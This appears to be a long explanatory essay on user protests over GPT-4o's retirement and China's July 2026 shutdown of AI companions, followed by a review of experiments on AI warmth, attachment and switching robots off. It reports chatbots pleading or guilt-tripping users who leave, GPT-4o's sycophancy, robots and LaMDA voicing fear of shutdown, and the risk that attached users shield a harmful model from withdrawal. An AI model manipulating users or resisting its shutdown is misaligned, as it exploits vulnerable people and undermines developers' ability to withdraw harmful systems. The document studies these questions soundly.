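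## How users resisted the loss of GPT-4o and of China's AI companions

Replika's users got their companions back and Soulmate's did not, but both apps were much smaller than ChatGPT and Doubao. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it within days and retired it in February 2026. In July 2026, several Chinese companies closed their companion features at almost the same time. OpenAI acted on its own and the Chinese companies were responding to new state rules, but users resisted in both countries.

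### How users got GPT-4o back

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. It had announced GPT-5 in advance but had not warned users that they would lose GPT-4o. Thousands of people complained within hours. Many told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in a Reddit question-and-answer session that ChatGPT had become stupider and asked for GPT-4o back.

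Altman soon agreed to let paying subscribers choose GPT-4o again, but said OpenAI would watch how much they used it before deciding how long to keep it. According to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site 量子位, this return is the campaign's only success so far. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move creative work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth".

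### What the first protesters wrote

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o, 13 percent described relying on it for work, and 6 percent did both. More than half fitted none of the study's categories. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so a few very active people could have shifted these figures considerably.

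Attached users often wrote about one particular companion. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one user wrote. Another wished for a chance to say goodbye to a companion called Hugh. A creative professional, by contrast, called the sudden loss of GPT-4o "a huge blow to business".

Lai also found that 28 percent of posts that mentioned losing a choice made claims about rights, consent or having a say, compared with 15 percent of other posts. The share reached 52 percent in posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed". But posts about lost choice were not clearly more likely to use the language of grief and friendship.

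The 52 percent is 16 of 31 posts, which Lai considers suggestive at best. Writing about being forced is also close to writing about rights, so the two word lists may partly measure the same complaint. Lai presents the result as an association, but campaigners later cited it as proof that their protest was a "mathematically predictable reaction" to coercion, a much stronger claim than the result can support.

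Few posts described moving a companion to another service. Lai draws on the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between leaving an organisation and staying to complain, and argues that these users couldn't leave because they thought their companion existed only in GPT-4o. This counts against the prediction from animism that people will try to move a persona to a new host. However, the posts cover just nine days, and OpenAI restored the model within that period, which left many users with little reason to move. By the autumn, several of the people Lee and colleagues interviewed had moved their companions elsewhere.

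### The retirement of February 2026

In late September 2025, users noticed that ChatGPT sometimes switched them from GPT-4o to another model when a conversation became emotional. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said this was a safety measure. Users started a petition asking OpenAI to stop passing off another model as GPT-4o, but the switching continued.

Altman had promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever retired GPT-4o, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026). In November 2025, OpenAI had not yet announced a schedule for removing it from ChatGPT, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model on 13 February, 15 days later.

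OpenAI said it had used the feedback from August to improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. In the *#keep4o Community Press Release* (2026), campaigners rejected this figure, arguing that OpenAI had calculated it as a share of about 800 million users, most of whom had free accounts and couldn't select GPT-4o. Petitioners had also said earlier that ChatGPT kept switching people to GPT-5, so anyone who wanted GPT-4o had to switch back by hand.

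These are reasonable objections to treating 0.1 percent as a measure of how many people wanted GPT-4o. If OpenAI did count all 800 million users, about 800,000 people chose the model each day. The main petition to keep it had 23,930 signatures by October 2026, about 3 percent of that number, so most people who still chose GPT-4o probably didn't sign.

OpenAI's announcement did not give safety as a reason, but the Wall Street Journal reported that the company made the decision partly because GPT-4o's potential harms were difficult to limit, according to *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal* (Jones, 2026).

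Campaigners demanded continued access to GPT-4o, the public release of its weights and a signed apology. They called on subscribers to cancel on 13 February if OpenAI refused. Nobody outside the company knows how many cancelled. OpenAI retired the model anyway, though business and education customers could use it in their customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Users kept their old conversations but could continue them only with newer models.

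One OpenAI employee advertised a "4o Funeral Celebration" on a San Francisco beach for the day of the retirement. Campaigners saw this as mockery, so it was unlikely to comfort them. On 28 February, about thirty people held their own vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters, bringing several hundred paper cranes and messages from users about how GPT-4o had helped them.

### A campaign with shrinking demands

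GPT-4o's supporters have asked for less and less, as 量子位 points out. At first they wanted the model back in ChatGPT. By February 2026, some were asking OpenAI to publish the weights so that others could run it. In late July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group repeated this request and asked OpenAI, failing that, to promise not to delete the model. On 7 October, a campaigner proposed that OpenAI release the finished model without its training data or methods. OpenAI had not responded to these requests by 11 October.

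If OpenAI released GPT-4o's weights, users would no longer need the company, just as AIBO's owners could manage without Sony. Yet the February 2026 petition for their release had only 472 signatures by October. Perhaps few people thought they could run such a model themselves, or few expected OpenAI to agree.

GPT-4o has also remained available through OpenAI's API, which lets other software use the company's models and which people with some technical skill could use to keep a companion running. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down the last dated versions of GPT-4o in the API on 14 January 2027. Its policy promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster timeline. The announcement gave three months' notice, and a developer complained on OpenAI's community forum that the company was acting "without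 required notice".

OpenAI has given longer notice before retiring some other models from ChatGPT. In May 2026, it announced that it would retire GPT-4.5 after 30 days and o3 after 90 days, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The protests over GPT-4o may have encouraged the longer notice, but OpenAI didn't say so.

Users have since objected to the retirement of a newer model. In November, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reported that users called the model's coming loss "painful" and considered its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior. Such complaints could come from people who loved a persona or from people who thought the old model did better work.

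### What China's rules forbid

China's Interim Measures for anthropomorphic AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The country's internet regulator and four other government bodies had issued them on 10 April, according to Jiang's *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* (2026). The measures apply to services that offer the public continuing emotional interaction by imitating a human personality, way of thinking and style of communication, according to a Japanese law firm's translation of the full text (シティユーワ法律事務所, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026).

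冷杉RECORD's *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (2026), a Chinese feature on users who lost their companions, quotes two provisions. One prohibits providers from pandering excessively to users or inducing emotional dependence or addiction that harms users' real relationships. The other prohibits them from offering minors a virtual partner or relative.

*你的AI对象，要被强制“下线”了* (虎嗅网, 2026), an article on a Chinese business site, lists further requirements. Providers must not use emotional manipulation to influence users' decisions or make it difficult for them to leave. They must show a reminder to anyone who has used the service for more than two hours without a break, and a human must take over if a user seems likely to self-harm. The rule about leaving is aimed at behaviour like the pleas that De Freitas found on five companion platforms when users said goodbye.

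None of these provisions forbids an adult from having an AI partner. The rules call for supervision to vary with the type of service, but the government hadn't published detailed standards by early July, according to *豆包、千问同步下线智能体功能，网友不满平台动作“一刀切”* (吕, 2026). ByteDance removed companions from Doubao but kept them on Maoxiang, a separate app for AI characters.

The companies closed these features because that was easier than making them comply with the rules. Users had created huge numbers of characters on Doubao and Qwen, and could turn even a practical assistant into a partner by talking to it affectionately. 虎嗅网 concludes that shutting the whole feature was the least burdensome way for such large general-purpose apps to avoid breaking the rules. Li's relationship with Scaramouche therefore ended because of how one company responded to regulation, and a different company might have responded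 differently.

### What Doubao and Qwen let users keep

Both companies announced the closures on 3 July, 12 days before the rules took effect. In its notice, Doubao attributed the decision to a product adjustment and did not mention the rules, according to 每日经济新闻's *突发！豆包、千问：将下线智能体功能* (2026). In one message, Qwen gave an earlier closing date, 10 July, for humanlike and user-made characters. Tencent and NetEase closed similar features.

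Doubao's three-month transfer period was limited. Users couldn't continue their conversations in Doubao after 15 July, though they could read and save them until 15 October. They could set up their characters again on Maoxiang and import messages they selected by hand, but the companion's memory did not transfer. Users whose companion was a public character made by someone else couldn't move any of their conversations. Qwen's users lost access to both their companions' settings and their conversations when the feature closed.

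Some people missed the warning. Zhan Wei, a woman in Shenzhen, had spent three days adjusting her companion's voice and manner when she created him. That July, while dealing with a death in her family, she went to talk to him and found that he had been gone for three days.

### How Chinese users responded

Users posted their private conversations online, called the companies heartless and filed nearly 1,000 complaints on consumer platforms. Some boycotted the transfer to Maoxiang and left it bad reviews. One man ordered 500 grams of fresh cow dung for delivery to the founder of the platform that had closed his companion. Others reportedly sued, though according to 冷杉RECORD, much of the talk about lawsuits was unconfirmed.

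A social media campaign urged people to call both the authorities and the technology companies, according to ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026). Some users uninstalled the apps in protest.

Many others focused on saving their companions. Three days before the closure, Xue Hanlin, a graduate student at Peking University, published a free tool for exporting conversations. More than 200 people bookmarked the instructions, and dozens wrote that they had used the tool to revive a companion.

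A woman who used the name Yezi paid to export 35,000 messages from a companion modelled on her former boyfriend. She condensed them into a few thousand words of memories and rebuilt the companion on another app within days. The new version no longer kept track of time or talked about a life of its own, but she was happy to have the companion back.

A woman surnamed Chen told Sixth Tone that she too had exchanged 35,000 messages with a copy of a former boyfriend. She tried Maoxiang, paid for a new version on another platform and joined a group defending users' rights, but "it never felt the same". Yezi and Chen may be the same person, interviewed a few weeks apart, in which case her satisfaction with the copy did not last.

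Some users didn't resist. Cheng Yu, who runs a hotpot restaurant in Shandong, understood why other users were angry but didn't think anyone could fight a big company. She had messaged her companion to ask what he wanted for dinner and tell him to wait for her to get home, but the app had already deleted him. She didn't try to rebuild him, and a month later she was still reading their old conversations at night.

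These cases support the prediction from animism better than Lai's posts do, but they also show that attached users don't always try to move a companion. Those who refused often thought it would no longer be the same companion, even with its memories.

### What protest achieved

| | GPT-4o, August 2025 | GPT-4o, February 2026 | Doubao, July 2026 | Qwen, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | None | 15 days | 12 days | 12 days, or 7 according to one message |
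| **What users could still do** | Talk to GPT-5 | Continue old chats with newer models | Save conversations until 15 October and recreate the character on Maoxiang | Use only what they had saved before the closure |
| **Response to protest** | Restored within days for subscribers | Not restored | Not restored by early September | Not restored by early September |

Protest worked only in August 2025, when OpenAI restored GPT-4o. The company could do this by putting the model back in a menu, and the people asking for it were paying customers who could cancel. OpenAI had also replaced GPT-4o with a model it considered better, so bringing GPT-4o back didn't mean exposing users to something the company had just called dangerous.

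By February 2026, fewer people were using GPT-4o, and families had begun suing OpenAI over its effects. The Chinese companies risked breaking a new regulation if they kept their companions, and they earned little subscription income from them. Users suggested that the companies charge for companions or check users' ages instead of closing the feature for everyone, but neither company had responded publicly by mid-August.

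Whether users protest against a company or a state does not fully explain whether they succeed. OpenAI granted users' demand for GPT-4o in August but refused the same demand the following February. In China, the government set the rules but companies chose how to comply. Users seem to have the best chance when a company can restore a companion cheaply and without legal risk. Luka restored Replika's old behaviour even after a regulator had intervened, but only for people who had already joined.

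### Whether notice or transfer reduced resistance

The 15 days' notice in February 2026 didn't prevent a protest. It gave campaigners time to start a new petition, write a press release and set a deadline for cancelling their subscriptions. Users also complained that the notice was too short, because they thought it broke Altman's promise of plenty of notice. We can't tell whether the protest would have been larger without a warning, since many people had stopped using GPT-4o by then.

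Advance notice of a closure can still help individual users, even when it doesn't reduce protest. Yezi spent the last days before the closure on an imaginary trip around the world with her companion, visiting Norway's fjords, a hotel in the Seychelles and Kenya's wildlife. She called it the last thing they could do together before their world collapsed. The trip was a private farewell, much like the goodbyes AIBO owners said before they mailed their robots.

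Nobody seems to have compared the number of complaints per companion user on Doubao and Qwen. This would be a natural comparison, because they closed on the same day and only Doubao offered a transfer. There is also no sign that the transfer satisfied Doubao's most attached users, some of whom made it a target of their boycott. It offered them a character with the right name but without the shared history they had wanted to keep.

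### Whether people resist because someone else ended the bond

Human bonds with pets suggest that people resist most strongly when someone else ends the bond, and the two protests partly support this prediction. People who had put up with forgetful companions and awkward updates protested when a company took the choice away. One ChatGPT user told OpenAI, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

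By contrast, users sometimes let a bond weaken of their own accord. Chris Smith, a trucking manager in Oklahoma, took his ChatGPT companion, Sol, on a Valentine's date in 2025. A year later, Jones reports, he had given up such dates and was spending Valentine's Day with his human girlfriend. He still talked to Sol, so the bond had become less important without ending, much as a dog can stop being treated as the family's baby but stay in the house.

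Lai found that posts about lost choice did not contain more language of friendship and grief. This complicates the prediction, because they should have contained more if people resist an imposed ending out of love for what they are losing. Reactance, people's tendency to resist when someone removes a freedom they thought they had, can explain why someone who used GPT-4o only for work would protest too. Attachment may make people care more about the loss without being the reason they call it unjust.

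Attached users who left GPT-4o voluntarily had no reason to post under #keep4o, but OpenAI's records would show how many of the people who returned to the model in August 2025 had stopped choosing it before February 2026. If many had stopped without complaint, the comparison with pets would be much more convincing.

The prediction based on robots was only partly right. Users with no machine to repair clashed more openly with the developer than AIBO's owners had with Sony, but they didn't try to repair and preserve what they had before protesting. ChatGPT users complained within hours of losing GPT-4o in August 2025, and few of the posts Lai studied described moving a companion elsewhere. In China, protests and rescue attempts began at about the same time.

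### Whether attachment could protect a faulty model

A developer may need to withdraw a model because it is harming people, and attached users may try to prevent the withdrawal. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* names two traits that could produce this conflict. One is "vulnerability to product sunsetting", which means users can lose a companion when a company changes it or stops supporting it. The other is a "propensity to engender protectiveness". A companion that expresses fear, need or suffering can make people want to defend it, whether or not it feels anything.

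The paper describes Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became concerned about the welfare of the company's LaMDA chatbot in 2022. The chatbot had reportedly told him it was afraid of being turned off. He looked for a lawyer to represent it and made confidential information public, and Google fired him.

AI safety researchers have long asked whether an AI system would let people turn it off. The paper adds what it calls the "empathic shutdown problem", which is whether people who feel for an AI companion would be willing to turn it off even if they believed it was dangerous. They might behave like relatives who shield a family member who has committed a crime. If many people refused to give up their companions, the total harm could be great even if each companion did only a little. The paper presents these causal claims as speculation for others to test.

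GPT-4o provides some evidence for the concern. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model praise almost anything users said and go along with obviously dangerous decisions, then withdrew it a few days later. Families began suing OpenAI that August, and seven lawsuits filed in November alleged that GPT-4o manipulated users' emotions over long conversations. If those allegations are true, the August protest kept a harmful model available to subscribers for another six months.

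However, OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as an upgrade, so the protesters weren't defying a safety warning. Many also deny that GPT-4o was dangerous. Campaigners describe it as an aid for disabled and neurodivergent people, and cite their own survey of 604 users. Among respondents who used GPT-4o for accessibility, 47 percent said their therapist viewed this positively and none reported a negative view. The people who answered the campaign's survey were probably those GPT-4o had helped most, so their answers are weak evidence of how often it did harm.

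The paper defines a different problem, in which hypothetical users know that a companion is dangerous but can't bring themselves to turn it off. GPT-4o's defenders dispute the danger. Attachment might still contribute by making them slow to believe evidence against a companion they love. Nobody has tested whether attached users are more skeptical of such evidence than other users.

The demand for GPT-4o's weights poses the greatest difficulty for safety, because people can copy published weights and nobody can withdraw every copy. The coalition argues that OpenAI itself had rated GPT-4o as low risk for cyberattacks, biological threats and acting autonomously. But the lawsuits concern emotional manipulation, which none of those categories covers. The paper suggests that developers could commit to releasing a companion's code if they close the service. This would protect users from losing the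 companion but make a dangerous one harder to stop.

Users' attachment delayed GPT-4o's retirement but did not prevent it. China's companies closed their companions in less than two weeks. On this evidence, a determined developer or government can still withdraw a companion from its attached users. If a model had to be withdrawn the same day, that would be harder, because there would be no time for the notice, exports and farewells that might make the loss more bearable.

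### What users say they are defending

Many users reply that they object to losing a choice they had paid for, with little warning and after promises to the contrary, and that they aren't trying to stop companies from fixing dangerous models. A company could meet much of this objection without compromising safety by keeping its promises, giving longer notice and letting users export everything they need.

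Some Chinese users went further, saying they had no emotional dependence on their companions and were defending their "digital intellectual property". 冷杉RECORD attributes this partly to a wish for wider public support and partly to shame. Admitting dependence would also have strengthened the case for the new rules, which were meant to prevent it. GPT-4o's campaigners have a similar reason to emphasise accessibility, because critics call their attachment unhealthy. The reasons protesters give are therefore weak evidence of why they joined.

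The campaigners' demands are better evidence. They have mostly asked for GPT-4o itself, and have kept doing so for more than eight months. If they objected only to lost choice and poor notice, they could have asked for a later retirement date and a good way to export their data. For the people still campaigning, at least, losing the model matters as well as how they lost it.

Anthropic has tried a compromise that avoids publishing the weights. It retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, according to 量子位. This lets attached users keep the model, and Anthropic can still withdraw it if it proves harmful. The compromise wouldn't help Doubao's users, whose companions ran into legal trouble, and keeping the model running costs money. A developer unwilling to pay indefinitely could announce a retirement a year ahead and see how many users still demanded the model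 back when the year ended.

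## What experiments show about forming a bond and switching a machine off

The people who campaigned for GPT-4o may have grown attached to it because of how it talked to them, or they may have been people who would have grown attached to any chatbot. Experimenters can separate these explanations by giving similar people different versions of a model. Interviews and posts can't, because users choose their own companions. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran two such experiments with 3,534 adults in the UK, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*.

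### Turning a model's warmth up and down

The researchers wanted to vary how strongly a chatbot encouraged users to form a relationship with it. They define a relationship-seeking model as one that jokes, expresses emotion, claims to have had experiences, confides in the user and acts as if the relationship matters to it. A relationship-avoiding model is formal and impersonal.

The researchers controlled the model's warmth with a steering vector, a list of numbers that they added to its internal activity while it processed text. They chose this over written instructions to be friendly because a participant could have told an instructed model to stop. When simulated users asked the steered model to change its manner, it barely did. The researchers trained the vector on thousands of pairs of replies, one warm and one cold, until adding it made the warm reply more likely and subtracting it made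 the cold reply more likely. If *h* is the model's activity at one layer and *v* is the vector, the steered model continues from *h* + λ*v*, where λ sets the dose. The trials used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 on Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from Meta.

In the main trial, 1,996 people began talking to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday, and 1,820 were still taking part at the end of the fourth week. Participants were randomly assigned a dose, a topic (personal matters or British policy), and a model that either remembered earlier sessions or didn't. In the second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later.

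### How people can want a model more while enjoying it less

Addiction researchers distinguish liking something from wanting it. The two usually go together, but a gambler may feel a strong urge to play long after the games have stopped being fun. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking participants after every conversation how likeable and engaging the model was. Their main measure of wanting was a weekly rating of the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".

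The table compares the two warm doses with the two cold ones, in points on 100-point scales.

| Measure | Warm models compared with cold | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | 7 points higher | The gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Helpful | No clear difference | The gap did not change |
| Sad that the week's conversations are over | 6 points higher | Rose in all groups, and faster with warm models |
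| Feels understood and connected | 10 points higher | Fell in all groups, and faster with warm models |
| More like a friend than a tool | 14 points higher | Settled within the first week |

People came to enjoy the warm models slightly less and the cold ones more, yet their sadness when the week's conversations ended grew faster with the warm models. This isn't necessarily a bad sign, since excitement also fades in good marriages while attachment deepens. But these participants also felt less understood as the weeks went by, so they missed the conversations more while getting less out of them.

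About 23 percent of participants liked the model less over time but grew sadder about the endings, which the researchers call a signal of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm model instead of a cold one, one more would show this pattern. If the warm model also discussed personal matters and the cold one discussed policy, the estimate would be one more for every 11. "Dependency" is a strong word for this, because the researchers classified people only by whether each rating rose or fell, not by how much.

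The sadness also rose mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose both the model and a paid daily task that 93 percent of them said they had enjoyed. Everyone earned the same pay, so losing it can't explain why sadness rose faster with warm models, but it could explain part of the rise in every group. Sadness that something is over is also different from wanting more of it. Better evidence of wanting comes from people who had talked to warm models, who said they were more likely to seek AI companionship in future, by about 6 points, though a single session had no such effect a month later.

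Engagement and attachment peaked at a dose of 0.5, and the warmest model, at the full dose, put some people off. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were steadily more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model matched a dose of about 0.3, so many people were already using chatbots nearly as warm as the version that produced the most attachment. Today's models are far more capable than Llama-3.1-70B, and the same warmth might affect people differently coming from a model that converses better.

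### What a month of conversation did for wellbeing

Warm models left people in a slightly better mood than cold ones, but this benefit shrank over the month. They made no detectable difference to depression, anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness or social connection.

At the end of the month, people who talked about personal matters had marginally worse emotional health than those who debated policy. They were no worse off than people who had only one session, so Kirk and colleagues suspect that they missed a benefit rather than suffered harm. This is tentative because people were not randomly assigned to the trials. An average effect near zero could also hide harm to a few vulnerable people.

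In a smaller trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 183 people spent 21 days either chatting to an AI companion or playing word games, a comparison that Kirk and colleagues lacked. According to De Freitas, the companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on people's relationships, and four weeks later the word games were more habit-forming. Some of the sadness that Kirk and colleagues recorded might therefore have come from losing a pleasant daily routine rather than the AI in particular, though this wouldn't explain the difference between warm and cold models.

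Surveys can follow people for longer. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness* describes one that followed 2,149 people in four countries for a year. But fewer than half completed all four rounds, and people who were already getting lonelier may have turned to chatbots for that reason.

### What the trials add to fieldwork

Interviews could show that Replika's users were attached but could not establish that its design had caused the attachment. In the main trial, researchers randomly assigned participants to different models, so the differences in attachment must have come from how the models behaved. Participants had signed up for a study rather than sought out a companion, unlike many of the people who talk to researchers about their AI partners.

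The effects were small, however. A 6-point difference in sadness suggests much less attachment than announcing an engagement to a chatbot does. The researchers also didn't test whether a different chatbot would do just as well, so the trials don't establish attachment in the full sense.

It is also unclear which part of the model's manner mattered. Steering it towards warmth made it more sycophantic, meaning readier to flatter users and agree with them. On one test, sycophancy rose from 37 percent at a dose of −1.5 to 89 percent at 1.5, a slightly wider range of doses than the trials used. Participants may have become attached partly because the model agreed with them, as happened with the student who had a Maoxiang companion.

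Random assignment also helps to test several ideas from the ethnographies:

- **Purpose.** Fieldwork among the Nayaka suggested that people's purpose matters. People whom the researchers told to discuss personal matters came to rely on the model more than those who discussed policy, by about 9 points, and this gap widened over the month. This supports the idea, although people given a topic may behave differently from people who come looking for company.
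- **Memory.** The fieldwork on animism implied that a companion's memory would matter too. Participants clearly noticed whether the model remembered them, but memory made little difference to most results. The warm models seemed to remember people even when they didn't, which may be part of the reason. A few hours of talk spread over a month may also be too little for a shared history to matter.
- **Familiarity.** Familiarity should make a chatbot seem less like a person if Guthrie is right, and more like one if Bird-David is. In fact, people's view of the model as a friend or a tool settled within a week and then stayed about the same. This is a problem for both theories, though four weeks is a short acquaintance by the standards of either.

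### Robots that asked to stay on

The best-known experiments on switching off a machine used robots. In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007), participants in the Netherlands spent eight minutes playing a code-breaking game with iCat, a small robot with an expressive face. They knew from the start that they would have to switch it off afterwards and that this would permanently erase its memory and personality. When the instruction came, the robot begged them not to. As they turned the dial, its speech slowed, like that of the computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

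All the participants switched the robot off. They took an average of 34.5 seconds if it had been clever and agreeable and 11.8 seconds if it had been neither, including the time they spent listening to it beg. Forty-nine people took part, but software and procedural problems left only 38 to analyse, and the longer average comes from only eight of them.

The researchers suggested repeating the experiment in Asia, because in Buddhist tradition even mountains can have a spirit. There was reason for caution, because Bartneck's own survey two years earlier had found that Japanese respondents were more worried about robots than Dutch respondents were.

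In *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) gave people more of a choice. Eighty-five participants, nearly all German students, spent ten minutes planning a week and answering questions with Nao, a small humanoid robot. A voice over a loudspeaker then told them they could switch it off if they liked. For half of them, the robot cried out that it was afraid of the dark and asked them not to.

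Of the 43 people who heard the robot object to being switched off, 13 left it on, compared with one of the 42 who heard no objection. Those who switched it off took 10 seconds on average if it had objected and about 5 if it hadn't. Most of the 14 people who left the robot on said they felt sorry for it, and six said they did not want to act against its will. A few gave other reasons, such as being afraid of doing something wrong.

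Nobody refused in 2007, but nearly a third of those who heard the plea refused in 2018, and the different instructions probably explain much of that gap. Horstmann and colleagues also describe experiments in which every participant obeyed when told to give a robot the strongest electric shock or to smash one with a hammer. Someone who has to shut down a faulty AI system will usually have an instruction and a good reason, so the 2007 result may better predict what they would do.

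The robot's plea made people hesitate more than affection for it did. Half of the participants in the 2018 study had met a chatty robot that told jokes and talked about its birthday, and the other half had met a businesslike one. People liked the chatty robot more and felt more stress after the decision to switch it off, but liking it did not make them hesitate longer. They hesitated longest, 14 seconds on average, when the businesslike robot pleaded, perhaps because this was so unexpected. The bomb-disposal teams Carpenter interviewed were also sad to lose their robots but still sent them towards explosives.

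Bartneck commented on the 2018 study in Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots*. He wrote that "the robots of today do not care" and that people needn't feel guilty about switching one off.

### Leaving or harming a language model

Most experiments with chatbots have not asked people to shut a model down. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), participants talked to a chatbot for about 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Some of the chatbots objected, much as Nao had. Others ignored the goodbye or described grabbing the user by the arm. Across experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies produced up to 14 times as much engagement after the goodbye as an ordinary farewell did.

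Anger and curiosity, rather than enjoyment, explained why people stayed in the conversation. Some also felt guilty or unsettled, according to Harvard Gazette's *I exist solely for you, remember?* (2025). So people can keep talking to a companion without enjoying it, in the first 15 minutes as well as after a month. But these people had only just met the chatbot, so their staying isn't evidence of attachment.

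*Moral Concern for AI* describes a game in which 498 Americans could earn a small bonus by harming GPT-4o. The model vividly acted out suffering when they took the money and thanked them when they refused. Most doubted that an AI can suffer, but on average they took the money in only 1.4 of three rounds, and they became less willing to as the game went on. They may have felt concern for the model, or they may have given up a few cents to avoid reading an unpleasant display of pain.

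Kirk and colleagues came closest to testing a real shutdown. At the end of each trial, they told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them either say goodbye to the model or leave at once. Saying goodbye took time and earned nothing extra. After the month-long trial, 44 percent said goodbye, and the odds were about twice as high as after a single session. Those who said goodbye had reported much more sadness about the conversations ending.

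People may say goodbye out of politeness, but politeness alone doesn't explain why goodbyes were more common after a month with the model. The difference might have another cause, since people weren't randomly assigned to spend more or less time with it. On average, goodbyes were no more common with warm models than with cold ones, because people who had used the coldest model said goodbye surprisingly often. About 16 percent of those people felt worse about the model afterwards, compared with 2 to 4 percent at the other levels of warmth.

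The task doesn't show whether a farewell helps people let go, which is the prediction drawn from human bonds with robots. Participants chose for themselves whether to say goodbye, and the researchers asked how doing so had changed their feelings about the model, not whether it had eased any grief.

How a shutdown looks may also matter. Oberlender and Erel (2025), in *It was Tragic*, had people sort screws while a robotic arm appeared interested in what they were doing, then asked them to switch it off to prevent overheating. For some, all its motors cut out at once, and for others, it folded inward gradually. This design can show how people interpret a shutdown, but it provides only weak evidence about whether they would resist one, because they had a practical reason to press the switch.

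### Why a minute's hesitation isn't months of resistance

The robot experiments measure how people respond when a robot they have just met pleads not to be switched off and they must decide themselves. A student who leaves Nao on gives up nothing and goes home ten minutes later. The GPT-4o campaigners had used the model for months and kept asking for it long after it was gone, so their protests show what some attached people do when a company makes the decision.

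Giving in to a machine's plea and defending a machine out of attachment can occur separately. Nao's plea worked on some people who had barely met the robot, so a machine that begs could get some protection even from people with no attachment to it. Attached users fought to keep GPT-4o without needing it to beg. The 30 percent of people who spared Nao therefore can't be used to estimate what share of users would resist a model's retirement.

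People who try to give up a chatbot they use heavily are a closer comparison. In UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, an account of research on Reddit posts, one user describes deleting the app and downloading it again every time. Neuroscience News reports that Character.ai made leaving harder by telling people who were deleting their accounts that they would lose "the love we shared". The Reddit posts can't show how common it is to struggle to quit.

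No researcher seems to have asked long-term users to delete or replace their own companion in an experiment. De Freitas and colleagues only had users imagine an update. A researcher could ask users how much money they would want for giving up their companion for a month, then hold a few of them, chosen at random, to their answers. Offering some users a copy with the same memories would test whether they would accept the persona in a new host, which none of these experiments did. Permanent deletion would be hard to justify ethically, given how upset some of Replika's and Soulmate's users were.

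### Whether it helps to know that it is a machine

The prediction from animism was that reminding users they are talking to a program would change little, but that a change in its manner would matter. The main trial supported the second part, since the model's manner alone affected attachment. However, each participant experienced only one manner, so the trial did not test what happens when a familiar model becomes cold.

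None of these experiments tests the first half directly, because none compared people who received a reminder with people who didn't. This gap is serious now that China requires reminders. A good test would also vary whether the reminder comes from the company or the companion.

Indirect evidence suggests that reminders would do little. Participants knew that iCat and Nao were robots, and most of those who played the game with GPT-4o doubted it could suffer, but many still hesitated or held back. Most participants in Kirk and colleagues' trials also did not think AI was truly conscious.

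But their beliefs could change. After a month, people who used a warm model were 11 points more inclined to say that AI systems seem conscious than people who used a cold one, and 5 points more inclined to believe that they really are. A single session had no clear effect on that belief. This fits Bird-David's account, though the researchers measured these beliefs only at the end, so they can't say whether the beliefs or the attachment came first. The change in beliefs also means that a reminder has to counteract weeks of conversation that push people the other way.

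## Whether people defer to AI as they defer to oracles

People care for pets and robot dogs without consulting them. When Noam asked his dog Albert whether he agreed with him, he wasn't looking for guidance, and AIBO owners didn't ask their robots for advice on decisions such as which job to take. Fieldwork on these bonds therefore can't predict whether users will defer to an AI companion, that is, adopt its judgment in place of their own. Yukaghir hunters trick their spirits, so a close relationship doesn't necessarily bring obedience. Oracles are a better comparison because people consult them about serious matters without being fond of them.

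### How the Azande questioned a poison

E. E. Evans-Pritchard did fieldwork in the late 1920s among the Azande, a farming people of Central Africa. His *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937) reports that they blamed witchcraft for most misfortunes, including illness, failed groundnut crops and scarce game, unless the cause was plainly something else, such as incompetence or a broken taboo. A sick man therefore wanted to know who was bewitching him. A husband might want to know whether his wife had a lover. The Azande put such questions to *benge*, a strychnine-like poison they made from the root of a creeper.

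The Pitt Rivers Museum's *Consulting the Zande benge oracle*, which describes a photograph Evans-Pritchard took in 1927, explains that people met away from their homes to keep the session secret and to avoid witchcraft. An operator handled the chickens, and a questioner spoke to the poison. A man who suspected a neighbour of adultery with his wife, for example, might question the poison about it.

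1. The operator held a chicken's beak and poured in a dose of the poison.
2. The questioner explained the case to the poison and asked it to kill the chicken if the neighbour was guilty and spare it if he was innocent.
3. If the chicken died, the operator dosed a second one. The questioner now reversed the terms and asked the poison to spare this chicken if its first answer had been true.
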